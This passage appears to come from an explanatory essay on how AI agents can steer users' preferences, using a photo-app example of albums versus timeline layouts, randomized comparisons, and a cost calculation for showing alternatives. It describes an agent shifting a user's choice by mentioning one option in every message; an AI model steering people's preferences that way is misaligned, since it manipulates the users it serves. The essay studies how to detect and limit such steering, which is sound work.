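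An agent can't observe both outcomes for the same person, because once she has seen the albums, she can't see the timeline alone for the first time. But developers can randomly assign some users to see both layouts before choosing and others to see only one, then compare the two groups. With 100 people in each group, a gap of 50 percentage points would be unmistakable, while a gap of 10 could be chance. Developers could also ask people a month later whether they would choose the same layout again and whether they approve of how the agent helped them.

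An agent also needs to know why a preference changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that developers should account for legitimate changes in people's moral preferences but might want to ignore illegitimate ones, which requires understanding what caused each change. If the owner switches from albums to a timeline because she keeps searching for pictures by date, the agent should follow her new preference, but if she switches because the agent mentions the timeline in every message, it should treat the change as weak evidence of what she wants.

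An agent can't determine from any of these forecasts which way of helping is right. The agent in Carroll and colleagues' model could predict every reaction perfectly and still not know. An agent should not assign probabilities to the possible answers and then wait to see whether the person is satisfied, since she may be satisfied either way. It can ask her how she wants to be helped, and follow rules that its designers have stated openly.

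How much effort the agent should put into showing alternatives depends on how much people lose by being steered. Suppose the layout someone would have chosen is worth 10 points to her and the other is worth 8. If the agent shows only the timeline, at least 50 of the 100 people lose 2 points each, an average of at least 1 point per person. The agent should show the albums as well if looking at them reduces the value each person gets by less than 1 point. When the choice is between the date formats "2019-06" and "June 2019", the loss is close to zero, so the agent can just pick one. A forecast that someone would endorse a layout "after seeing the alternatives" covers only the alternatives the agent thought of.
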